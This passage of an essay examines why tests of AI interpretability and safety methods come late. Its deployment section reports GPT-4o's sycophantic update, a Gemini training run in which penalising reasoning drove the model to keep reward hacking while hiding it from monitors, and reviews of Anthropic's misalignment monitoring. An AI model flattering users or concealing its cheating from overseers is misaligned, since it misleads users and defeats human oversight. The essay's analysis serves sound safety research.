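Users seldom work with arbitrary models, and they often want something narrower than a guarantee. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay for practitioners, argues that a method can mislead in one scenario and still do more good than harm overall. For a weighted sum, SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, which is what anyone would want. The essay reports that, in practice, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. It concedes that nobody can feasibly show whether explanations do more good than harm, since that would require a representative sample of their uses. Its argument therefore relies on experience, much of it with models simple enough to check.

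In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) tried to establish how simple a model has to be for explanations of its predictions to be informative. They imagine a user who knows the type of model and what it predicted for one person. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the user still considers possible, measured by how well models in that set could fit random labels. SHAP meets this definition for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

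It also fails for sums of one-feature functions if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. This weakens the essay's argument, because SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly in such models. The contribution at one income cannot be inferred from the contribution at a slightly different income if the function can jump anywhere in between. Developers could fix this by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity, or by guaranteeing that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar people. The standard is demanding, though, and someone who only wants a prediction broken into parts may not need to know about anybody else.

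Feature rankings can also be unreliable for simple models when the features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from the fact that equally good models can rank features differently. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely mainly on the first and another mainly on the second. A ranking therefore can't be faithful to both models and also stay the same when a developer retrains. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked. This result is harder for practitioners to set aside because correlated features are common in ordinary data.

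### Certified bounds for sparse autoencoders

Proofs can also bound how badly a method fails. Ladner and Althoff applied this idea to what they call interpretable replacement networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026). These networks include sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a language model's activations, and transcoders, which imitate one of its processing steps. Researchers treat features found in the replacement as features of the model, so the replacement needs to match the model.

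Ladner and Althoff first measured whether an SAE's 20 strongest features survive rewording. They recorded a model's activations for several paraphrases of a sentence and searched the surrounding range for the point where the features changed most. On average, GPT-2's SAEs kept the equivalent of about 11 of the 20 features when the paraphrases differed by a single synonym, and about five when another language model had reworded the whole sentence. The corresponding figures for Gemma 2 2B's SAEs were about 18 and 14.

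The experiment doesn't establish that SAEs are as fragile as these figures suggest. The search could set each of GPT-2's 768 activations anywhere between its lowest and highest values across the paraphrases, and most such combinations correspond to no actual sentence. In the paper's main example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" activates four features related to biology. The evidence that these features disappear comes from a combination of activations that the search found, not from a reworded sentence, although Ladner and Althoff present the disappearance as the effect of a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone". GPT-2 itself is also sensitive to wording, and its predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

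The certified part of the work bounds how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's anywhere in that range. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the worst difference, and a verifier, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every possible output, gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, the worst difference was modest in early layers and grew in later ones, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still allow meaningful interpretation.

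They proved that their method's upper limits are valid, and used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify each step they had added to an existing verifier. The proofs cover one layer at a time and do not cover the paraphrase tests, which are ordinary experiments. The proofs also do not establish that a feature's label is right, or that the SAE has a feature for everything dangerous the model might represent.

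Retraining one GPT-2 SAE to account for the verifier's limits cut the certified difference by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the SAE easier to read. But Ladner and Althoff could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive across the range.

### Why simple arguments took years

Little of this work needed much computing power. Geirhos and colleagues used existing networks and reported no special computing requirements. They write that their theorem starts from an idea that "might seem trivial", that a visualization seeks a function's maximum. The core proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* is four lines long, and Ladner and Althoff ran all their experiments on a laptop. Yet the fooling circuit came more than five years after Olah and colleagues' visualizations, and the first version of Bilodeau and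 colleagues' paper, dated December 2022, came more than five years after SHAP and integrated gradients.

Researchers could also have tested the 2017 visualizations by copying attacks on other explanation methods. Geirhos and colleagues list earlier work that altered networks to produce misleading explanations, including attacks on Grad-CAM in 2019 and on SHAP in 2020. Other researchers had already fooled an early visualization method in 2015.

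For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), part of the delay was technical. An SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, and the memory a standard verifier needs grows with the square of that number. Ladner and Althoff found a shortcut that reduces the time and memory about 32-fold.

A better explanation for the wait for the theorems is that nobody had stated the claims precisely enough to refute. Supporters of feature visualization had written that it helps people understand what a network detects. Before proving anything, Geirhos and colleagues had to collect such statements and decide that understanding a unit means being able to predict its activation. They accept that others may define understanding differently. Günther and colleagues also call defining a useful explanation their key challenge. The lack of precise claims explains less about the wait for the circuit, which needed only a unit that behaved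 the same and had a different picture.

The author lists suggest that few people were working on these questions. Been Kim co-wrote the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, the impossibility theorems for feature attribution and the paper with the fooling circuit. Blair Bilodeau co-wrote the last two. Geirhos, Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel also worked on the circuit, and had earlier helped run the experiments in which people interpreted visualizations. The dates may therefore largely reflect when each of these researchers had time to take up the next question.

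## What deployed systems have shown

When developers deploy a technique before anyone has tested it, the evidence about whether it works has to come from its use. A popular chatbot has far more users than any experiment has participants, but its use is far from a rigorous test. There is usually no control group, because everyone gets the same model, and developers often change several things at once. If this year's chatbot behaves better than last year's, the cause could be a better reward model, a new filter or a change in what people ask. The developer also keeps the records, decides what counts as a failure and chooses how much to publish.

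### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

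OpenAI first explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave much more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

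It did not disclose the weights, but an example with invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and the user ratings.

| | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, weighted 90% and 10% | Total, weighted 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

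Training makes candid answers more common with the first set of weights and flattering answers more common with the second, even though each signal's scores for the two answers do not change.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving each to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require a sycophancy test before launch. The testers' impressions were therefore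 its only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI released it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

This trial was closer to a rigorous test than most of what happens in deployment, because an A/B test has a control group. Its weakness was that it measured success with the same kind of rating that had served as a reward during training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the usual measures in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, training will produce more of it, and it will look like an improvement in the trial. Researchers avoided this problem in the laboratory experiments on over-training by judging quality with something other than the reward. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI was the testers' unease, which the company overruled.

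The failure also differed from the one in those experiments. People disliked the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' over-trained model produced, but the people who tried the new GPT-4o liked it, so the added signal may have predicted approval quite well. But immediate approval was a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted from the model, and probably to what many users would have wanted on reflection.

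The episode shows that a model can pass its developer's tests and please users in a trial, yet still have a fault serious enough for the developer to withdraw it within days. It doesn't establish that the thumbs ratings caused the fault. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Restoring the old version reversed all of them at once, so the recovery doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the ratings by training the same model with and without them and measuring sycophancy in both, but neither account includes such a comparison or any figure for how sycophantic the model had become. The episode also isn't evidence against reward signals in general, since by OpenAI's account another reward signal had been preventing the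 problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

Outsiders know about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to publish a second account, since the first did not mention them. The programmer Simon Willison had criticized the first account as "relatively thin", and in *2nd May 2025* (2025) he compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes.

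### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating, often with the help of another model. This safety technique works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. A training mistake at Google accidentally tested whether it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

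| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The model therefore used 61% fewer terms that openly discussed shortcuts, but it did not take fewer shortcuts. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in suspicious words would then have come from the model describing its hacks more blandly or briefly. A developer who counted such words would have seen a large improvement even though the cheating got worse.

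Google had an approximate control group in a comparable run, where mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google removed the reasoning from view. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But Google analysed an existing run rather than designing an experiment, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. A small run also cannot show how often Gemini 4 Argon itself hides shortcuts. Finally, unmentioned hacks have to be recognized from the solutions alone, which is easier for some kinds of cheating than for others.

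Researchers had already warned in 2025, based on controlled studies that included work at OpenAI, that a model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalize a model's reasoning. The warning was evidently hard to follow. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that grading had put pressure on its models' reasoning too, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

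A model's reasoning could also become uninformative if the model can control what it writes there and has a motive to do so. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew it when the model came out because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet. Anyone who relied on reading the model's reasoning at that point had no standard test of how easily the model could alter it.

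### Low risk for a different reason

A deployed system can also behave well for reasons that have little to do with its safety techniques. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic supported this rating partly by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do something harmful without being noticed, and that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped detection. It based the second claim partly on its experience with earlier models. It also cited experiments in which it had deliberately trained models adversarially, and an assessment of the current models' alignment. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize evaluations more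 often than the company believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the independent evaluator METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

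METR assessed Anthropic's evidence and ran no new experiment. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe has little bearing on whether the alignment training worked. Bayes' theorem can put a number on this. If p is the prior probability that a technique works, its probability after an uneventful year is

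p × Q_works / (p × Q_works + (1 − p) × Q_fails),

where Q_works is the chance of an uneventful year if the technique works and Q_fails is the chance of one if it doesn't. Suppose that p is 50% and Q_works is 99%. If the models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, Q_fails might be 95%, and a year without one raises the probability that the technique works only to 51%. If the models were so capable that a failed technique would leave only a 10% chance of an uneventful year, the same record would raise it to about 91%. An uneventful year is strong evidence only if a failure would probably have caused something that people noticed.

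Capabilities are also growing, so a conclusion that depends on their limits can go out of date. In November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, so crossing it would not contradict METR's October conclusion about misalignment, but it would make limited capabilities a less dependable reason to expect the next models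 to be safe.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a more general obstacle, arguing that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Vague claims had similarly delayed the theorems about feature visualization.

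### Failures that users cannot see

OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, because anyone who talked to the model could notice it. Anthropic took far longer to notice a fault in the classifiers it uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers did not cover chats by contractors until April 2026.

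Presumably very few contractors asked for help with a weapon, so the filters would have had almost nothing to block, and their absence made little visible difference. A filter that was running but didn't work would have been just as hard to notice in those chats. To find out whether a filter works, a developer has to send it a mix of harmless requests and requests it ought to block, and count its mistakes on each kind.

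## Why the tests came late

Sending a filter requests that it should block takes little work, as did several of the tests that ended long waits. The delays have at least seven possible explanations. Researchers may have lacked the means to run a test, or had no right answers to test against. Companies kept some systems private. Persuasive pictures may have made testing seem unnecessary. Researchers are rewarded for new methods, both in their careers and at conferences. Developers benefit from being able to point to a safety method, and methods can change faster than critics can test them.

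The dates suggest that some tests of debate and reward models came late because researchers lacked the means to run them, and that closed access delayed a public benchmark for reward models. They also suggest that researchers had the means to test saliency maps, probes and feature visualization earlier than they did. Career incentives and commercial interests are plausible but unproven explanations, since the evidence for them comes mostly from opinion papers, anecdotes and studies of other sciences.

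### Tests that researchers could have run earlier

If a lack of means caused a wait, the test should appear soon after the means do.

| Test | What it needed | Available from | Test published | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps with randomized weights | A trained classifier and random numbers | December 2013 | By June 2018 | 4½ years |
| Probes with control tasks | Random labels | October 2016 | September 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
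| People's predictions from feature visualizations | The 2017 images, photographs and a few participants | November 2017 | October 2020 | 2 years 11 months |
| Debate with human debaters and judges | People and reading passages | May 2018 | April 2022 | 3 years 11 months |
| Debate between strong language models | A model such as GPT-4 | March 2023 | Late 2023 | About 8 months |
| Systematic over-training of reward models | A large reward model to serve as the standard | Early 2022 | October 2022 | 7–9 months |
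| SAEs against ordinary probes | Ready-made SAEs for a capable model | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 | About 6 months |

Saliency maps are the clearest case of a technique that could have been tested much sooner. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that two simple tools, randomization and Spearman's rank correlation, which Spearman published in 1904, were enough to reach most of the 2018 paper's conclusions.

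Only some tests of debate had to wait for better AI. Tests with language models as debaters needed capable models, and they followed within a year of GPT-4. The first measurement of human judges' accuracy used arguments written by people, so researchers could have run it in 2018. It came four years later, partly because OpenAI's team spent some of that time working on the rules of debate.

The explanation fits reward models better than the raw lags suggest. OpenAI first trained language models on human comparisons in 2019, and its researchers showed the effects of over-training a year later. The systematic study was not possible until researchers had a reward model good enough to stand in for human judges.

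The short waits in the table all ended in 2022 or later, when far more people were available to run tests. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper calling for conferences to publish refutations, reports that submissions to NeurIPS grew tenfold in less than ten years and passed 27,000 in 2025. A larger field might have tested saliency maps within months too, so the table cannot separate the effect of new tools from that of more researchers.

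### Missing answers and vague claims

Researchers have no verified account of what happens inside a large neural network against which to check their explanations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such an account exists only for networks built to work in a known way, and that checking a hypothesis about an ordinary network takes a lot of time and labour.

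The lack of known right answers makes it hard to test deception probes, since researchers cannot confidently label a model's lies, and SAEs, since nobody can list a language model's true features. It explains much less of the delay for older techniques. Testing saliency maps by randomizing the network's weights doesn't require knowing the correct map. The right answers for feature visualization were always available, because anyone can run a photograph through the network and read off a unit's activation.

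Tests often came late because no one had made a claim precise enough to test. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make one, starting from the statement that neurons which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how a network works. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding some would show very little. A stronger version predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. For example, switching off neurons that respond to curves should hurt recognition of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and specifies which result would favour it.

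Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a related problem in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. The word "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, so two papers that seem to disagree may be about different things. Newer methods that intervene on a network have helped somewhat. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who use these methods more often state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, though it rates the hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It recommends a stable unit to intervene on, a predictable effect and clear criteria for failure.

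Vague claims explain the delays in the cases with known dates better than missing answers do. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the original claim for saliency maps was precise enough for Samek and colleagues to test in 2015.

### Systems that outsiders could not examine

Closed access delayed outsiders more than it delayed testing as a whole. Nathan Lambert described reward models as "almost nonexistent in the open" in *Evaluations*, the March 2024 Interconnects newsletter post that announced RewardBench. Lambert also wrote that evaluating chatbots had become cheap only for big technology companies. One run of AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a language model judges the answers, cost between 5 and 15 dollars. That adds up for a university group that relies on free computing credits, though it is little compared with the cost of training.

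RewardBench nevertheless scored more than 30 models in its first release, so a benchmark was feasible by then and might have been feasible a year or two earlier. OpenAI had its own reward models throughout and published two studies of over-training. Closed access therefore explains why outsiders couldn't compare reward models, but not why the companies that had them published no common benchmark.

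The SAE comparisons show how quickly tests can follow once a technique is publicly available. Google released a large collection of trained SAEs in mid-2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues had tested them by early 2025. But lack of access cannot explain the waits for tests of saliency maps or feature visualization, because the photograph classifiers were public and Google had offered free software for making the visualizations since 2018.

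### Persuasive pictures

Leavitt and Morcos make the fullest case that pictures discouraged testing. They argue that a vivid image can make people feel they understand something even when the image misrepresents it, as with saliency maps that only trace edges.

An example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár shows how misleading an image can be. Suppose a neuron responds to random static, in which each pixel varies independently around grey. The single most probable image is then a plain grey square, because every pixel is at its average. A method that searches for the "optimal" image might therefore return the grey square, which looks nothing like static.

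Surveys confirm that many researchers relied on examples. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few images that looked reasonable, and one in five tested the method with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that just 0.7% of papers tested explanations on people. That review covered a much wider literature, which probably explains much of the difference.

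Low rates of user testing are not always a fault. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, even when a less intuitive explanation is more faithful to the network. They also found that two-thirds of the papers offered more than anecdotes, so most researchers did not rely on pictures alone, although what they measured may not have been the central claim.

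Any satisfying result may postpone a test, even if it isn't a picture. Probes produce a percentage, so they should have been tested sooner if pictures were the main cause of delay. Instead, they waited exactly as long for control tasks as the 2017 feature visualizations waited for an experiment with people. This is only one pair of techniques, and the match to the month is a coincidence. Leavitt and Morcos say something similar about neurons that respond to a single concept, which appeal to people through their meaning rather than their appearance. One research group found a neuron that seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. Another group later switched it off, and the network could still label sentiment almost as well.

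### Careers, conferences and the reviewers of 2018

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reviewers rate papers on new methods mainly by how well the methods perform, and that this creates bad incentives. Lipton and Steinhardt write that peer review favors technical novelty. In a part of their paper they label speculation, they suggest that rapid growth has left too few experienced reviewers, and that press coverage and investors reward exaggeration. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) reports that very few papers have studied incentives for rigor in machine learning, so there is little research to test this speculation against. It also cites work in which sharing code and replicating others' results were associated with more citations, which suggests that rigor can be rewarded.

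The first public version of a test usually appears before review ends, so conference reviewers cannot have caused the lags directly. Incentives could have lengthened the lags only by discouraging people from starting a test or writing it up.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who noticed that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because the new algorithm's inventors had set up the standard one badly. The researcher said publicly that the community would not value a paper about this, and explained the flaw only on Twitter. Nobody knows how many such findings go unpublished. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce, and several of them have written refutations themselves.

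The published reviews of Adebayo and colleagues' saliency paper allow a more direct look at how one refutation fared. Three people reviewed it for NeurIPS in 2018:

| Reviewer | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, but "wouldn't argue too strongly against rejection" | New idea, but flaws in the experiments and presentation |
| 2 | "Marginally below acceptance" | Sound tests, but too few measurements and too little discussion |
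| 3 | Raised to 8 after the team replied | Important contribution, with more methods and photographs added |

None of the reviewers objected to the paper for being a critique, and the first gave novelty as a reason for the good score. Their complaints were mostly ordinary. For example, some Guided Grad-CAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to another method's, and the introduction still contained a reminder to "cite several saliency methods".

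Some of the reviewers' technical questions turned out to be important. The first reviewer asked what would happen if the team randomized the network from the input upwards, which Hedström and colleagues tried in 2024. The third suspected that multiplying by the input was a problem in itself, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in 2021 that it was.

The reviewers also seem to have preferred constructive work. The first noted that the check could identify bad explanations but couldn't really identify good ones, and doubted that designing methods to pass it would advance the field much. The third wanted the paper to recommend methods for future use. Both requests were reasonable, but meeting them requires a critic to do more than show that something fails.

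These reviews show that a refutation could get a fair hearing, although one with flaws was nearly rejected. They don't show how often refutations were rejected, because the conference did not publish reviews of papers it turned down. The paper became the best-known test of saliency maps, and the researchers who ran the 2020 experiment on feature visualization later published several more critical studies.

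Critics may also underestimate how many colleagues agree with them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed 327 researchers who study language technology. Of those who took a side, 67% agreed that most research in their field was of "dubious scientific value", but respondents had guessed, on average, that about 48% would. One interpretation in the paper is that critics keep quiet in public. The sample was about 5% of the eligible researchers, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. "Dubious" could also mean anything from unsound to unimportant.

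### What happens to refuted work

A test shortens the period of misplaced trust only if people hear about it. The best data on this come from psychology and economics, where large projects have repeated published experiments.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three of these projects. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure. Experts betting on the results had predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting findings, though they say their data cannot establish this.

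A larger study seems to contradict them. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that a failure reduced citations by 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year.

The two findings are compatible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared failed papers with successful ones, while Clark and colleagues compared failed papers' citations with the number expected for those same papers. A popular paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than an obscure successful one. The loss of trust is also larger than the loss of citations. If 12% of the 20.8 remaining citations mention the failure, about 18.3 do not, which is 24% below the original level. This calculation combines two samples and assumes nobody cited the papers critically beforehand.

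The source of a contradiction also matters. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* describes an experiment in which about 180 participants rated their belief in a finding that later evidence had contradicted.

| How the contradiction appeared | Average belief |
|---|---|
| In a different journal, not acknowledged by the original researchers | 58.6 |
| In the same journal, not acknowledged by them | 41.3 |
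| In a different journal, acknowledged by them | 20.8 |
| In the same journal, acknowledged by them | 13.9 |

Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in SAEs, so its announcement that it was making SAE research a lower priority was close to an acknowledgement of this kind. If AI researchers react as these participants did, the announcement probably persuaded more people than an outside critique would have.

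There is no comparable study of machine learning, but Schaeffer and colleagues give examples. A published critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper. In another example, OpenAI introduced a formula for the distance between models in its summarization study, and Gao and colleagues used it in theirs. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit for best-of-n sampling, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has recalculated the results. The correction would not change the finding that choosing from too many answers lowers quality, because that depends on the number of answers, but it could change comparisons between best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal distances.

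### Developers' interest in untested methods

A company that can point to a safety method may gain customers, investors and goodwill whether or not the method works, so it has a motive not to test the method too closely. Lambert complained in 2024 that evaluations had become as much marketing as measurement.

*Safetywashing* (2024) shows how developers could mislead people about progress on safety without lying. It compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlate strongly with ability and with the computing power used in training. If a truthfulness benchmark consists of factual questions, for example, a larger model will score higher because it knows more, and its developer can report the increase as progress on safety. The finding doesn't show how often companies do this or whether it has delayed any test.

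The dated cases fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI researchers exposed over-training in the company's own reward models, Google researchers co-wrote the 2018 saliency paper, and Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with SAEs. For reward models, commercial interest may even have encouraged testing, because over-training a chatbot makes it a worse product. Similar delays occur where nobody is selling safety. In 2021, researchers re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements earlier papers had claimed.

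A company can still decide which results to publish, and outsiders cannot count the tests it kept private or never ran. Commercial interest may therefore matter more for deployed products than for published techniques.

### Methods that kept changing

Critics of a method that changes quickly risk testing a version its users have already abandoned. The third NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that the submission covered only gradient-based saliency methods, whose weaknesses were already known, and wanted the team to include newer methods that tried to overcome those weaknesses.

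Leavitt and Morcos note that some researchers who found faults in saliency methods used their findings to design better methods, and others then found serious faults in those. Integrated gradients is an example. Its inventors showed in 2017 that several existing methods could give importance to pixels the network ignored, or miss pixels it used. They designed integrated gradients to avoid both faults, but a year later it gave mixed results in the test with randomized weights.

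Changes in the methods seem to explain little of the wait for a first test, because the main targets stayed the same long enough for critics to test them. Guided backpropagation barely changed from December 2014 until it failed in 2018, and the 2017 feature visualizations were still standard in 2020. Changes matter more after a first test, because a supporter can always reply that the next version fixes the problem. The main studies of the newer methods MACO and VITAL, for instance, left out the comparison with photographs that the older visualization method had lost.

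### Who ran the tests

Many of the critics had a stake in the techniques they tested. Been Kim, a co-author of the 2018 saliency paper, had helped invent SmoothGrad, one of the methods it examined, and was also developing an alternative to saliency maps. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2017 paper on reward models and the 2020 study that showed the effects of over-training. John Hewitt had published a widely used probe for grammar a few months before the paper on control tasks.

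Researchers with a competing method ran the first rigorous test of saliency maps, in 2015, and their own method performed best. In two other cases, the testers had not developed the technique they tested. University researchers tested feature visualization with people in 2020, and another group was the first to measure human judges' accuracy in debates.

This pattern makes it unlikely that inventors and users generally resisted testing. A simpler explanation, as with the proofs about explanation methods, is that few people were both able and free to do the work. The need for unfamiliar skills may have added to the delay. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that deep learning researchers may be uncomfortable running experiments on people, which feature visualization needed.

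### The case for waiting

Most new methods never attract many users, and testing all of them would waste effort. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) simulates this trade-off for psychology. In one version of the model, scientists repeat every positive result before publishing it. In the other, they publish immediately, and the community repeats only the results that attract interest, roughly the top tenth.

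The simulation starts with 100 experiments, of which about 9 look for an effect that exists. An experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, so the expected number of positive results is

9 × 0.80 + 91 × 0.05 ≈ 12.

Repeating every positive result took about 12 more experiments, whereas repeating only the most interesting tenth took one or two. Both approaches confirmed the same number of interesting, true effects, but repeating everything first required about ten extra experiments, or 10% of the total. When a good theory guided the research, there were more positive results to repeat, and the extra experiments approached 40% of the total.

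Lipton and Steinhardt report similar objections to their own call for higher standards. A 2012 paper that transformed image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for separate tests might not have been worthwhile. High standards can also discourage unusual ideas, and in economics they have made publishing a single paper take several years.

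An early test can also give a discouraging result for an idea that needs more work. Short debates did not significantly help human judges in 2022, but longer debates did a year later. Researchers kept working on debate after the first result. If they had treated that result as final, they would have dropped debate too soon.

These arguments justify waiting to test a method until people start to rely on it, but not for years after that. In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model, interest in a result prompts a replication. Yet Google's free software made feature visualization easy to use in spring 2018, and the first experiment with people came two and a half years later. The model also doesn't account for harm in the meantime, although doctors' tools and chatbots expose people to a method's faults before anyone has tested it.

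The argument that rigorous tests take too many resources is also weak for several of the longest waits. It is partly convincing for debate training, which takes a powerful model and many training runs. But Lipton and Steinhardt reply that their standards often require only a few extra days of experiments, and redrawing saliency maps for a network with random weights would have taken no longer.

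## What would shorten the wait

The easiest remedy is to publish a null baseline with the method. A paper proposing a new kind of saliency map would also show the method's maps for a network with random weights, and a paper proposing a probe would report the probe's score on random labels. Running such a test when guided backpropagation was introduced in December 2014 would probably have revealed the fault that others found in 2018. A baseline usually takes little extra work, although one for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes more computing because researchers have to train a second autoencoder.

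A baseline helps only if someone decides beforehand which result would count against the method. Alain and Bengio ran something close to a baseline in 2016 but did not treat the result as evidence against probes. Inventors also choose their own baselines, and almost any method can beat a weak one. The check itself may be flawed, as the disputes over saliency maps showed. Outsiders would still need to run their own tests.

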